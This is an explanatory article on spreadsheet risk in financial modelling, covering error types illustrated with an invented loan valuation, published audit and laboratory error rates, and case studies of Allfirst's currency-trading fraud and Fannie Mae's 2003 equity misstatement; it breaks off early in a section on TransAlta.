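# Spreadsheet risk in financial models after the accounting scandals and the 2008 financial crisis

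## How spreadsheet models work and go wrong

Spreadsheet risk is the chance that using a spreadsheet leads to a financial loss, a false report or a bad decision. Companies and banks do much of their accounting, valuation and risk measurement in spreadsheets, mainly in Microsoft Excel. The people who build these spreadsheets are usually accountants, traders or analysts with no training in writing software. In March 1999 academics in Greenwich and Cardiff and officials of HM Customs & Excise, then a British tax authority, founded the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group to study the problem, as Chadwick recounts in *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!* (2007). The accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the financial crisis of 2008 made spreadsheet risk a concern for auditors and regulators too.

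### A small model

A spreadsheet cell can hold a formula instead of a number, and the formula can refer to other cells, so changing one cell changes every result that depends on it. A financial model is a set of linked calculations that turns data and assumptions into a value, a forecast or a measure of risk. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) uses a narrower definition that covers only forecasts over time, but the structure in its *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), in which inputs feed calculations and calculations feed outputs, fits models of every kind.

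Take an invented bank that lent £1,000,000 for five years at 6% interest. Investors now ask for 8% on loans like this one, so nobody would pay the full million for it, and the bank wants to know what it is worth. An analyst builds this sheet:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount lent | 1,000,000 | |
| 2 | Interest on the loan | 6% | |
| 3 | Return investors ask | 8% | |
| 4 | Year | Payment | Value today |
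| 5 | 1 | 60,000 | 55,556 |
| 6 | 2 | 60,000 | 51,440 |
| 7 | 3 | 60,000 | 47,630 |
| 8 | 4 | 60,000 | 44,102 |
| 9 | 5 | 1,060,000 | 721,418 |
| 10 | | Value of the loan | 920,146 |

The inputs are the three figures at the top and the year numbers. Everything else is a formula. Cell C5 contains `=B5/(1+$B$3)^A5`, which calculates how much money, invested today at 8%, would grow to £60,000 in a year. The dollar signs fix the reference to B3, so when the analyst copies the formula down the column, the references to the payment and the year move down while the 8% stays the same. Cell C10 contains `=SUM(C5:C9)`.

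A working model in a bank has the same parts but far more of them, and its result may depend on a chain of thousands of cells across several files. *Enterprise Spreadsheet Management* (Baxter, 2008) describes the common case of a year-end spreadsheet that draws its figures from monthly files. Baxter's company sold software for controlling spreadsheets and so had an interest in the problem, but the weakness is easy to reproduce. Suppose the year-end file collects the total from cell C10 of the loan sheet, and someone with only the loan sheet open inserts a row near the top. The total moves to C11, and the next time the year-end file updates, it can pick up the last payment, £721,418, which is now in C10.

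Hidden rows can cause errors that are hard to notice. Excel lets a user hide a row to tidy the screen, but an ordinary sum still includes it. Modellers often test a sheet with made-up figures before the real data arrive, and a test figure left in a hidden row still adds to the total, where readers won't see it. ICAEW advises against hiding rows at all, because people miss them and can change or delete them by accident. Croll (2009), in *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse*, describes how a new spreadsheet seems transparent to its user but becomes opaque when it grows or passes to someone who did not build it.

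### Four ways to break it

A formula can refer to the wrong cell. If the analyst clicks on B2 instead of B3 while writing the formula in C5 and copies it down, all five payments are discounted at 6% a year instead of 8%. The total comes to exactly £1,000,000, which is £79,854 too high but looks right because it matches the amount the bank lent.

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008), the standard classification in the field, classes typing errors, pointing errors and other simple slips as mechanical errors. If an analyst makes a mistake once and copies it, leaving five cells wrong, Panko would count one error. This convention affects the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error, which researchers began to measure in the 1980s.

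Now suppose the analyst chose B2 on purpose, believing that a loan should be valued using its own interest rate. The formula is the same, but Panko would call this a logic error, meaning that the builder has chosen the wrong method or turned the right method into the wrong formula. This one comes from misunderstanding finance. Others are mathematical, such as dividing by one plus 8% times the number of years, which ignores compounding and values the loan at £958,264.

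An auditor who finds a bad formula can rarely tell whether its author typed carelessly, did not know the business, did not know Excel, or wrote it correctly and had a later user spoil it. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) object to most classifications of errors for this reason in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They instead sort errors by what an auditor can see, such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell. The cause still matters for preventing errors, because a colleague who points out a slip will usually get it fixed, while a warning about a logic error may be ignored. Panko and Halverson saw this happen when they watched students build spreadsheets in groups, and they named such errors Cassandra errors.

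**A sum that misses a row.** The analyst writes `=SUM(C6:C9)` in the last cell, which leaves out the first year's payment, so the loan appears to be worth £864,590. In Panko's scheme, an omission is something that should be in the model but is absent. This example is mild because a careful reader can compare the sum with the column above it. (If the mouse merely slipped, this is another mechanical error rather than an omission.) If the borrower also owed a fee at the end of the loan and the analyst never entered it, there would be no cell or formula to check, and a reader could find the gap only by comparing the sheet with the loan contract.

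Typing a number over a formula can cause an error that appears only later. For example, at month-end someone replaces the formula in C9 with the figure it currently shows, 721,418. Nothing changes on the screen, and the total is still right. Some weeks later, investors ask for a 10% return, and a colleague updates the discount rate in B3. The values of the first four payments fall, but the fifth, in C9, stays the same. The sheet shows £911,610 when the loan is worth £848,369.

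Panko separates quantitative errors, which make a result wrong immediately, from qualitative errors, which make a wrong result more likely later. The typed-over cell starts as a qualitative error and becomes a quantitative one when the rate changes. Panko and Halverson's original 1996 scheme had no category for overwriting because they had studied people building spreadsheets, and overwriting happens when people use them.

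The model assumes that the borrower will pay in full. If the borrower repays only half of the £1,000,000 at the end, the loan is worth £579,854 instead of £920,146, even though every formula in the sheet is still correct. No cell states the assumption, so a reviewer who reads every cell will not find it. Croll, writing just after the financial crisis, lists unstated assumptions among the risks that spreadsheet researchers had not studied, along with a habit of mind called reification, after a passage by the writer Nassim Taleb. A guess that would sound vague in conversation looks like a fact once it appears in a grid. The last three digits of £920,146, for example, suggest a precision that the 8% rate used to calculate it cannot support.

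These kinds of error overlap, and researchers have never agreed on one list. The *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) found no accepted classification, because a scheme that suits one purpose may not suit another. Panko similarly notes that designers want categories that suggest different remedies, while courts want categories that help assign blame.

People can also make the same changes on purpose. An analyst whose bonus depends on the loan could lower B3 from 8% to 7% and add £38,852 to its value, and the cell would look the same if the analyst honestly thought 7% was right. Croll considers spreadsheets an ideal place for fraud because the data and the program sit in the same cells, so anyone who can edit one can edit the other. Panko distinguishes such violations from errors, which are inevitable and carry no blame. The analogy is with research on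 road accidents, where speeding is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. Rittweger and Langan (2010), in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations*, relay Panko's examples of culpable inaccuracy, including window-dressing a position with false facts or assumptions and building a spreadsheet without enough experience. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because many companies have no written policy to violate.

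### Why staff build their own tools

End-user computing (EUC) means software that staff build for their own use, outside the IT department, most often in spreadsheets. *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets* (McGeady and McGouran, 2009) traces it to the personal computer and to easy-to-use tools such as Excel, which let people with little or no formal training build increasingly complex applications. Standards for developing, testing and changing these applications were often poor or absent.

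In 2003 an official of the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, explained the spread of spreadsheets with a "budget paradox". Baxter credits the term to the official, named Buckner, and Croll sets out the argument. A department needs a new system but cannot get an IT budget for it, which implies that the firm cannot afford the system. Yet some salaried employee always has the time to build it in a spreadsheet, which implies that the firm can. The salary is never recorded as a cost of the system, so the spreadsheet looks free, and nobody budgets for testing it.

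A year later the same regulator added the builder's point of view. Staff who write these tools know exactly what they need, which is an advantage over any outside developer. But they want the tool only to do their real job, and documenting or checking it takes time away from that job, so they have little reason to do either. A spreadsheet meant to be used once turns out to be useful and stays in use. When running it becomes routine, the firm hands it to someone less well paid, who follows the instructions exactly without understanding the formulas.

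This is reasonable from the department's point of view, and the regulator did not oppose EUC. Baxter points out that weather derivatives and credit derivatives (contracts that pay out on the weather and on borrowers' defaults) once looked equally promising as new businesses. Weather derivatives were still rarely traded years later, and a bank that had bought a proper system to handle them would have wasted its money. Problems start when people keep calling a spreadsheet "temporary" as an excuse for leaving it unmanaged. Baxter's firm found program code from versions as old as Excel 95 in spreadsheets that its clients still relied on about a decade later. Some firms ban spreadsheets from critical work. Baxter thinks such bans fail, partly because a spreadsheet becomes critical gradually, so no one can say when its user broke the rule.

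Auditors might have caught errors that the builders missed, but for years most of them did not examine spreadsheets. Cleary, Ball and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating the use of Software Agents*, report that IT auditors examined the main information systems and regarded spreadsheets as the users' problem, while internal auditors reviewed business processes without examining the tools behind the decisions. Murphy (2008), in *Spreadsheet Hell*, finds the same gap in the management of spreadsheets, between the IT department and the business users. CobiT, a widely used framework for controlling IT, did not help much because its text did not mention spreadsheets, though it could be adapted to them, as *Applying the CobiT Control Framework to Spreadsheet Developments* (2008) set out to show.

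The neglect undermined otherwise sound controls. Ray Butler, who audited spreadsheets for HM Customs & Excise, warned in a remark quoted by Chadwick that a single spreadsheet in an accounting system can subvert the controls in all the other parts. In the invented bank, the accounting system may record who entered the loan's value and require a manager's approval. But if the value came from cell C10, the manager has approved whatever the analyst's formulas produced.

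### When the number reaches the accounts

If the bank publishes the loan at £1,000,000 when the right figure is £920,146, its accounts contain what accountants call a misstatement, meaning a wrong or missing figure. Under *AS 2810*, a misstatement can arise from error or fraud. That standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

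A misstatement is material if it could sway a reasonable investor. Many companies and auditors used to treat anything under 5% as too small to matter. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, rejected that shortcut in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They said 5% can serve as a first guess, but a smaller misstatement may be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or helps managers earn a bonus. A misstatement of £79,854 would be negligible for a large bank, but it could turn a small lender's £50,000 profit into a loss.

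Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures meant to prevent misstatements or catch them before the company publishes its accounts. Locking the formula cells is a preventive control, and having a second person recalculate the loan is a detective one. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a material weakness is a flaw in those procedures that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught in time. A lender that depends on the loan sheet and never checks it may have a material weakness even in a year when cell C10 is right.

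Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Supervisors' full definition of a "model" came later and has changed since. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, states that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. The loan sheet, with all its formulas restored, values a loan that runs its full five years. If the bank uses it to price a loan that the borrower may repay early, the answer will be wrong even though no cell contains an error.

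## What early studies found about error rates, 1987 to 2005

Researchers began counting spreadsheet errors in 1987, fifteen years before the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to frauds at Enron and other companies. Some audited spreadsheets that companies relied on. Others asked volunteers to build a small model whose correct answer the researchers knew.

The best-known figures come from a table that Panko compiled in 2005, which combines seven audits covering 88 working spreadsheets. The auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Five of the audits also measured a cell error rate, which averaged 5.2%. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, used the table to warn companies about the spreadsheets behind their published accounts.

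### Audits of working spreadsheets

| Auditor | Files | What counted as an error | Files with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, at NYNEX, 1995 | 1 | An original mistake, ignoring its knock-on effects | 1 | 1.2% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | A main result off by at least 5% | 21 | |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | A mistake that could affect a decision | 20 | |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | An original mistake, ignoring its knock-on effects | 2 | 2.2%, 2.5% |
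| HM Customs & Excise, 2000 | 7 | A mistake that raised the tax due | 6 | 0.4% |
| University of Klagenfurt, 2002 | 3 | An irregularity that the developer accepted as an error | 3 | 0.1%, 1.3%, 6.7% |
| Mercer, 2004 | 30 | An "issue" that the reviewer raised with the developer | 30 | 6.9% |
| All seven | 88 | | 83 (94%) | 5.2% |

Hicks, who worked at the American telephone company NYNEX, audited a single capital budget of 3,856 cells. A team of three checked each main module, with the developer on hand to answer questions (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008, *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*). The teams found 45 errors. Panko and Ordway's table shows that one omission would have thrown the budget off by more than a billion dollars, but their text puts the figure at several hundred million. Panko (2006) points out in *Spreadsheets and Sarbanes-Oxley* that even an error of that size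 was too small a share of the total for anyone to notice by asking whether the result looked reasonable.

The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG ignored small errors, but each still found errors in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited. These are the most alarming figures in the table, and they are hard to check. KPMG announced its result in a press release on the value of business modelling. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) criticize most of the seven sources for giving little or no information on how the auditors defined or looked for errors.

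The lowest average error rate, 0.4%, came from the British tax authority. *Is this spreadsheet a tax evader?* (Butler, 2000) reports that customs officers had audited taxpayers' spreadsheets since 1985 and by the late 1990s had written a program, SpACE, to help. An officer used it to trace the chain of cells from the inputs to the tax due, then checked copied formulas and 14 types of high-risk cell, such as formulas that depend on numbers stored as text. The true rate was at least 0.4%, because the officers did not read every formula and counted only errors that meant the taxpayer owed more tax.

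Most of the 5.2% average comes from Lawrence and Lee, who reported to Australian actuaries in 2004 on project finance models that the consultancy Mercer had reviewed. Such models forecast whether the income from something like a power station will repay the loans used to build it. The 30 most valuable models had 2,182 unique formulas on average, where a formula copied along a row counts once. Pryor (2004), in *Newsletter Sep 2004*, a monthly on risk in financial services, reported that nine of the 30 had error rates above 10%, and that the smallest model had the highest rate, above 20%.

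Powell and colleagues found that Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% was the share of formulas on which a reviewer had raised an "issue" in the first version of a model. Lawrence and Lee did not define an issue, and developers revised the models six times on average before finishing them. The figure therefore describes drafts, and it covers 30 of the 43 files behind the 5.2% average. The other 13 files average about 1.3%. Panko and Ordway themselves conclude that people make errors in about 2% of unique formulas even when they work carefully. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. In four large studies that Panko cites, inspectors found faults in 1.5% to 2.6% of lines of code.

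In the Klagenfurt audit, the error rate depended heavily on the definition of an error. Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2008) examined three workbooks from the accounts department of an international company, with 78 worksheets and 60,446 filled cells. They ran their own auditing software, showed each irregularity to the developer and counted it only if the developer agreed it was a fault. They counted 1,832 faulty cells (3%), but only 241 cells (0.4%) contained quantitative errors. They found no wrong result big enough to do the company serious harm.

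### Models with a known answer

An auditor can never be sure they have found every error in a working spreadsheet. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting a task and comparing each participant's model with the correct one. In the earliest such study, Brown and Gould (1987) filmed nine experienced users as each built three spreadsheets from written descriptions. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors.

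Panko later used a deliberately easy task, working out the cost of building a wall, which required almost no knowledge of accounting. When information systems students first tried it, 38% made errors, according to *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016). In 1999 Panko and Sprague gave it to 102 undergraduates and 26 business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and 35% of each group got it wrong. Among 17 business students with at least 250 hours of experience, four (24%) got it wrong. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence that experience does not help, because the experienced group was so small.

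Working in groups made a clearer difference. In another experiment by Panko and Halverson, 86% of people working alone produced an incorrect spreadsheet, compared with 27% of groups of three. Across all the experiments Panko had collected by 2000, about a thousand people built 1,170 spreadsheets. Most had only 25 to 50 cells, yet 51% contained errors. Some reviews quote laboratory cell error rates as high as 21%, but that figure includes typing slips that participants had not yet had a chance to correct.

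Powell and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to companies. A working spreadsheet is usually much larger, several people may build it over months, and repeated use gives them a chance to notice mistakes. A 1997 experiment by Teo and Tan suggests that repeated use is a weak safeguard. Participants built a model, then changed some of its inputs in a second session to see what would happen. Only 13 of 70 corrected any errors in that session, and the participants added more errors than they removed.

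People who built spreadsheets seldom suspected that they had made a mistake. In 1999 Panko and Featherman asked participants how likely it was that their spreadsheet contained an error. The median answer was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands. These were students, but overconfidence also occurs among experts in many fields, and an actuary once assured Pryor that their own spreadsheets had never had a bug.

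In one contrary study, Nardi and Miller interviewed spreadsheet users in 1991 and concluded that the users worried about errors and tracked them down before any harm was done. But Nardi and Miller did not audit the spreadsheets, so they relied on what the users told them. Panko and Ordway describe a vicious cycle in which a company that never tests its spreadsheets never learns how many contain errors, and so sees no need to test them.

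### Chains of formulas

A cell error rate of 2% sounds tolerable, but a single result may depend on dozens of formulas. Let p be the chance that any one formula is wrong, so that the chance it is right is 1 − p. If n formulas feed the result, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

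1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 50, the chance that all 50 formulas are right is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one error. The same sum for some of the rates above gives:

| Error rate per formula | 10 formulas | 50 formulas | 200 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (HM Customs & Excise) | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1.3% (average without Mercer) | 12% | 48% | 93% |
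| 2% (Panko and Ordway's conclusion) | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5.2% (average of all five audits) | 41% | 93% | over 99% |

The disagreement over the true error rate matters mainly for small models, because at any rate from 1.3% upwards, a model with 200 separate formulas almost certainly contains a mistake.

Errors are often not independent, most obviously when people copy formulas, as the analyst did with the wrong interest rate in the loan sheet. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that Powell's team later found that one mistake affected about ten cells on average. If errors always came in blocks of ten, 50 cells would behave like five independent ones, and a 2% error rate would give about a 10% chance of at least one error instead of 64%. Fewer spreadsheets would contain errors, but those that did would have more wrong cells, because the expected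 number per spreadsheet would still be one.

Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, accounts for copying by calculating the chance of error from unique formulas only. If 1% of them are wrong, a spreadsheet with 150 to 350 unique formulas has a 78% to 97% chance of containing an error, which is in line with the audits. The match is only mild support, since a different assumed rate would have given a different range, and Pryor found it hard to establish whether the spreadsheets actually contained errors.

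Even when only unique formulas are counted, errors can be linked because the same person usually writes many of the formulas. Suppose half of all builders never made a mistake and the other half got 4% of their formulas wrong. The average error rate would still be 2%, but the share of 50-formula models with an error would be about 44%. Real builders differ less than that, though the rates in Mercer's 30 models ranged from 3.1% to 22.5%. Applying the probability formula to an average rate therefore tends to overstate how many spreadsheets contain errors.

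### What the 94% measures

Panko's earlier table, published in 2000, covered 367 spreadsheets and reported errors in only 24% of them. The later table leaves out audits from before 1995, on the grounds that auditors' methods had since improved. This reasoning has some merit. In one of the older studies, Cragg and King had one person spend about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five.

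But 273 of the 367 files came from one audit, which Butler reported in 1992. The audit counted only errors that led to more tax, and found them in 11% of the files. In 2000, the same tax office used the same threshold and found errors in six files out of seven. Its officers may have become better at finding errors, at choosing which files to open, or both.

Butler (2008) explains in *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* how tax officers chose which spreadsheets to inspect. Before looking at any formulas, an officer estimated how much money depended on the spreadsheet. If the sum justified going on, the officer asked whether the business had and followed a spreadsheet policy, whether the developer understood the tax rules, and what testing and documentation had been done. Poor answers made a full inspection more likely. The tax authority came across thousands of spreadsheets and could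 examine only a small proportion in depth, according to *Spreadsheet Risk* (2007). A good selection method should produce a high error rate among the files picked, so we can infer little from that rate about the rest.

Mercer's 30 models, by contrast, were the ones with the most money at stake, and their builders may have been unusually careful. Pryor notes that selection can push the figures in either direction, and that auditors also miss errors, which pushes the figures down. None of the seven audits took a random sample, so the 94% describes spreadsheets that somebody thought worth auditing. It is not a reliable estimate for the millions of small spreadsheets that nobody would pay to have checked.

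An error in a spreadsheet also does not necessarily mean a material misstatement in the accounts. Panko treats Coopers & Lybrand's 5% threshold as the mark of a material error, although the SEC's staff had warned against relying on that rule of thumb alone. The firm measured the error against the spreadsheet's own result, whereas materiality depends on the company's accounts as a whole. The invented bank's loan, overvalued at £1,000,000, would have counted as wrong in that audit whatever the size of the bank. A much smaller percentage error in a spreadsheet that calculates the whole company's revenue could matter far more. One of Lukasik's two models overstated the value of an investment by 16%, and whether that was material would depend on the size of the investment.

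Software inspections offer an indirect guide to how many spreadsheet errors are serious. Inspectors classed between 13% and 42% of the faults they found in program code as major, and two of the studies that Panko cites put the share at a quarter. If a quarter of spreadsheet errors were also major, a 2% error rate would mean a 0.5% rate of major errors, and a chain of 50 independent formulas would have a 22% chance of containing at least one.

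Panko's most direct evidence on severity comes from two interviews in 2003 with senior people at two British firms that audited spreadsheets, including some audits required by law. Each firm audited about 36 spreadsheets a year. Both interviewees said they had never seen a major spreadsheet without errors, and both estimated that about 5% had extremely serious ones. One called these "show stoppers", meaning errors that would have had major consequences if the auditors had not caught them.

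The 5% figure rests on the memory of two people and, at 36 audits a year, amounts to about two spreadsheets a year per firm. It could be too low. A single auditor checked each file and may have found only half the errors, and most of the files followed standard formats that probably made mistakes less likely. The show stoppers were also far larger than an error needs to be to count as material. The share of important spreadsheets with a material error could lie anywhere between the interviewees' 5% and Coopers & Lybrand's 91%, and the studies published by 2005 could not narrow that range.

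## Losses and misstatements at Allfirst, Fannie Mae and TransAlta, 2002 to 2003

In the best-known accounting frauds of the period, executives misreported their companies' finances. At Enron, an energy company, they used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. At WorldCom, a telephone company, they recorded everyday running costs as investments, which made profits look bigger. Spreadsheet errors did not cause either fraud or Enron's collapse, although researchers have since studied thousands of spreadsheets that Enron's staff left behind.

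Spreadsheets did play a part in three other cases that became public between February 2002 and October 2003. All three appear on lists of spreadsheet horror stories, which disagree about the amounts and the causes. An investigators' report and the companies' filings are better evidence.

### Allfirst and the trader's computer

John Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). He did not come to work on Monday 4 February 2002, and within days the bank established that his trading had lost $691.2 million. In March AIB (2002) published the findings of an inquiry by the law firm Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group, which was headed by the former bank regulator Eugene Ludwig. The *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), usually called the Ludwig report, draws on interviews with about 55 present and former employees. The investigators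 had 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so they described their findings as preliminary.

Rusnak told managers that he made money from small price differences between currency options and the currencies themselves. Most of his real trades were simpler bets that the yen would rise. The yen fell, and around 1997 he began to hide his losses with options that did not exist.

A put option gives its buyer, in return for a premium, the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose Rusnak had lost $20 million (the figure is invented). He would type two trades with the same Tokyo bank into Allfirst's trading system. In one, Allfirst sold the bank a put option on yen, with a fixed price far above the market price, for a premium of $20 million. In the other, Allfirst bought a put option with the same fixed price for the same premium. The two payments cancelled out, so no money had to move.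 The option Allfirst had sold expired that day and was off the books by the next morning. The one it had bought ran for about another month and stayed on the books as a $20 million asset that covered the loss. Before it expired, Rusnak replaced it with another.

These trades made no sense, because two options with such different lifetimes should not cost the same and no bank would let an option worth $20 million expire unused. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they began, so nobody looked at them. An employee in the back office, which processes trades, should have confirmed every trade with the bank on the other side. Rusnak apparently persuaded him to skip these pairs because no cash changed hands and calling Tokyo or Singapore would have meant working in the middle of the night. The investigators considered the missing confirmations the most critical failure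 of control.

Rusnak needed no spreadsheet for any of this, but he used spreadsheets to defeat two other controls. The first was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. Allfirst's program simulated 1,000 possible sets of exchange rates, calculated the profit or loss under each, and took the tenth-worst result, a loss that only about 1% of outcomes should exceed. His VaR limit was $1.55 million.

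The employee who was supposed to independently check Rusnak's VaR used a spreadsheet that took some of its data from Rusnak's own computer. The data included "holdover" trades, which traders made too late in the day for the trading system to include. Rusnak invented them. If he held $100 million of yen, for example, a false late sale of $90 million would cut the position in the spreadsheet to $10 million and reduce the VaR by about nine-tenths.

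A real late sale would have appeared among the next day's trades, so simply checking for it there would have exposed the trick. AIB staff later sampled 58 days from a three-month period and found holdover trades on 52 of them. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton note that Rusnak sometimes left the same false trade in place for three days in a row.

The second spreadsheet supplied the exchange rates that Allfirst used to value Rusnak's positions each day. In 2000 a risk-control analyst proposed a spreadsheet that would take the rates directly from Reuters, the data company, so that staff no longer had to check them by hand. Rusnak said he needed the rates too and suggested supplying them from one of his files. The rates therefore went from Reuters to his hard disk and then to a shared database. In July 2000 a colleague in risk assessment wrote in her notes that "the trader/s could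 manipulate the rates". When she asked why the back office did not have its own connection, the analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for one.

In the spring of 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak to e-mail them the spreadsheet. They saw at once that the cells for the yen and the euro, his two main currencies, were linked to his computer, bypassing Reuters. Allfirst replaced the arrangement in October 2001, but nobody checked whether he had used those links to falsify prices. AIB's trading experts later found that he had. The false prices kept his reported losses within his monthly stop-loss limit of $200,000. He seems to have stopped falsifying prices in April 2001, about when his colleagues obtained the file.

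The dates suggest that the rate spreadsheet contributed little to the total loss. Rusnak had already lost $89.8 million by the end of 1999, before the spreadsheet existed. The loss was $300.8 million at the end of 2000 and $674 million a year later, and much of it came after he had stopped falsifying the rates. The VaR spreadsheet probably mattered more, because VaR was the only measure of currency risk in the briefing books of the committee that oversaw the trading. But the false options also lowered the VaR by appearing to offset his real bets, so even a clean spreadsheet would have produced a figure that was far too low. The investigators concluded that no single weakness caused the whole loss.

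By 2001 Rusnak also needed cash. Finance staff and auditors had asked why his trading tied up so much of the bank's money, and his supervisor told him to reduce the amount. Starting in February, he sold five genuine options for a total of $300 million, in effect borrowing from the buyers. He then entered false trades that appeared to buy the options back, which removed the debts from the books. The bank eventually found $291.6 million of assets that did not exist, $397.3 million of unrecorded debts and $2.3 million of ordinary trading losses.

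Auditors had come close to finding the fraud in August 2000, when they checked whether staff had confirmed a sample of 25 trades. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were bogus, so each additional option in the sample would have had about an even chance of exposing the fraud.

A supervisor eventually noticed two trade tickets on a desk without confirmations. He told the employee to confirm all such trades, and when he found more unconfirmed tickets in late January 2002, he had the employee phone the Asian banks that night. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade them. Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations, which he had made on his personal computer and stored in a file called "fake docs".

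Rusnak pleaded guilty in October 2002. Prosecutors said the false profits had brought him large bonuses, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Ex-trader pleads guilty to fraud*. His bonuses for 1998 to 2000 totaled $328,543, a tiny fraction of what the bank lost on his bets. The Irish Times' *Rusnak prison sentence includes treatment for substance abuse* reports that he was sentenced to seven and a half years for one count of bank fraud, after prosecutors dropped six other charges.

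### Fannie Mae's understated equity

Fannie Mae, which has a US government charter, buys home loans from lenders, packages them into securities and sells them to investors. It published its third-quarter results on 16 October 2003 and revised them thirteen days later. Fannie Mae's *Form 8-K/A* (2003), the amended report it sent to the SEC, attributes the change to "computational errors", most of them made in applying a new accounting standard, FAS 149. That standard treated most of the company's commitments to buy mortgages as derivatives, which a company must carry at their current value.

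The errors affected other comprehensive income. This consists of gains and losses that go directly into shareholders' equity without passing through profit, such as a rise in the price of a bond that the company has not sold. A reconciliation in Fannie Mae's second *Form 8-K/A* (2003), dated 30 October, sets the old and new figures side by side:

| Millions of dollars | 16 October | 29 October | Change |
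|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealized gains on securities | 2,136 | 3,415 | +1,279 |
| Cash flow hedging results | −2,408 | −2,551 | −143 |
| Accumulated other comprehensive income | −16,364 | −15,228 | +1,136 |
| Shareholders' equity | 16,388 | 17,524 | +1,136 |
| Core capital above the legal minimum | 1,351 | 1,316 | −35 |

Fannie Mae had understated its equity by $1.136 billion, the difference between $1.279 billion of omitted gains and $143 million of omitted hedging losses. No cash had left the company. The correction left net income unchanged at $2.666 billion but slightly reduced the company's cushion of capital above the legal minimum.

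Some press accounts at the time misreported Fannie Mae's error. Crowley's (2003) *$1.2 Billion Fannie Error Helps Case for More Oversight* reported a mistake in calculating earnings, and the $1.2 billion in its headline matches no line of the reconciliation. National Mortgage News' *Street OK with Fannie Snafu for Now* also described the changes as adjustments to earnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business & Finance* correctly reported a $1.1 billion error that understated equity.

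The filing does not mention a spreadsheet. Jayne Shontell, the executive in charge of investor relations, blamed "honest mistakes made in a spreadsheet" in a statement quoted by Crowley, and argued that the episode showed the company's controls working as they should. Fannie Mae's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), looked into the cause and wrote to the company on 24 February 2004. An employee had changed a formula in an Excel spreadsheet without approval, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO IDs 70 Flawed Accting Systems at GSE*.

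Shontell had a point, because staff found the error during their normal review for the quarterly report. Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2003) gives a share count for 31 October, two days after the correction, so the misstatement appeared in an earnings release but did not reach the quarterly accounts. However, the control that should have stopped the employee from changing the formula had failed, and investors had already received the wrong figures. The error was 6.9% of the equity first reported, above the 5% rule of thumb for materiality, though it did not affect profit. Investors' reaction is hard to interpret. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Accounting Error Snags Fannie Mae* (2003) reported that the shares dropped sharply when news of a revision leaked early, then recovered part of the loss the same day.

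OFHEO was more concerned about the number of such spreadsheets. Accounting Today's *OFHEO to Fannie Mae* (2004) reports that the company relied on more than 70 end-user systems in financial reporting alone, and that the regulator thought they carried a "significant risk of error". Inman (2004) reports that OFHEO also found weaknesses including poor documentation, too little testing and inadequate backups. OFHEO gave Fannie Mae 30 days to produce a plan for automating the FAS 149 calculations. The company also had to plan a replacement for every other end-user system in financial reporting or explain why it should stay.

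Fannie Mae's far larger accounting scandal became public in September 2004, and people easily confuse it with the company's earlier misstatement because both involved the same regulator and similarly numbered standards. Under an agreement described in OFHEO's *Fannie Mae Directors Agree to Correct Accounting Treatments, Raise Capital Surplus* (2004), the company had to start complying with FAS 91, which covers loan fees and related costs, and FAS 133, on derivatives. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), OFHEO had found that the company's departures from these rules made profits look steadier than they were and, in at least one case, helped executives reach a bonus target.

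Fannie Mae's accounting scandal led to a $6.3 billion restatement and a $400 million penalty. OFHEO alleged deliberate misconduct by three executives in charges now published by its successor, FHFA (2023). The 2003 spreadsheet error made the company look poorer than it was for thirteen days, and nobody accused the employee who changed the formula of doing it on purpose.

### TransAlta's mismatched bids

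TransAlta, a Calgary power company, sold electricity in New York State, where moving power between two places costs more when the lines between them are congested. The state's grid operator auctions transmission congestion contracts, which protect their holders against that cost. TransAlta had taken part in the market since March 2002.

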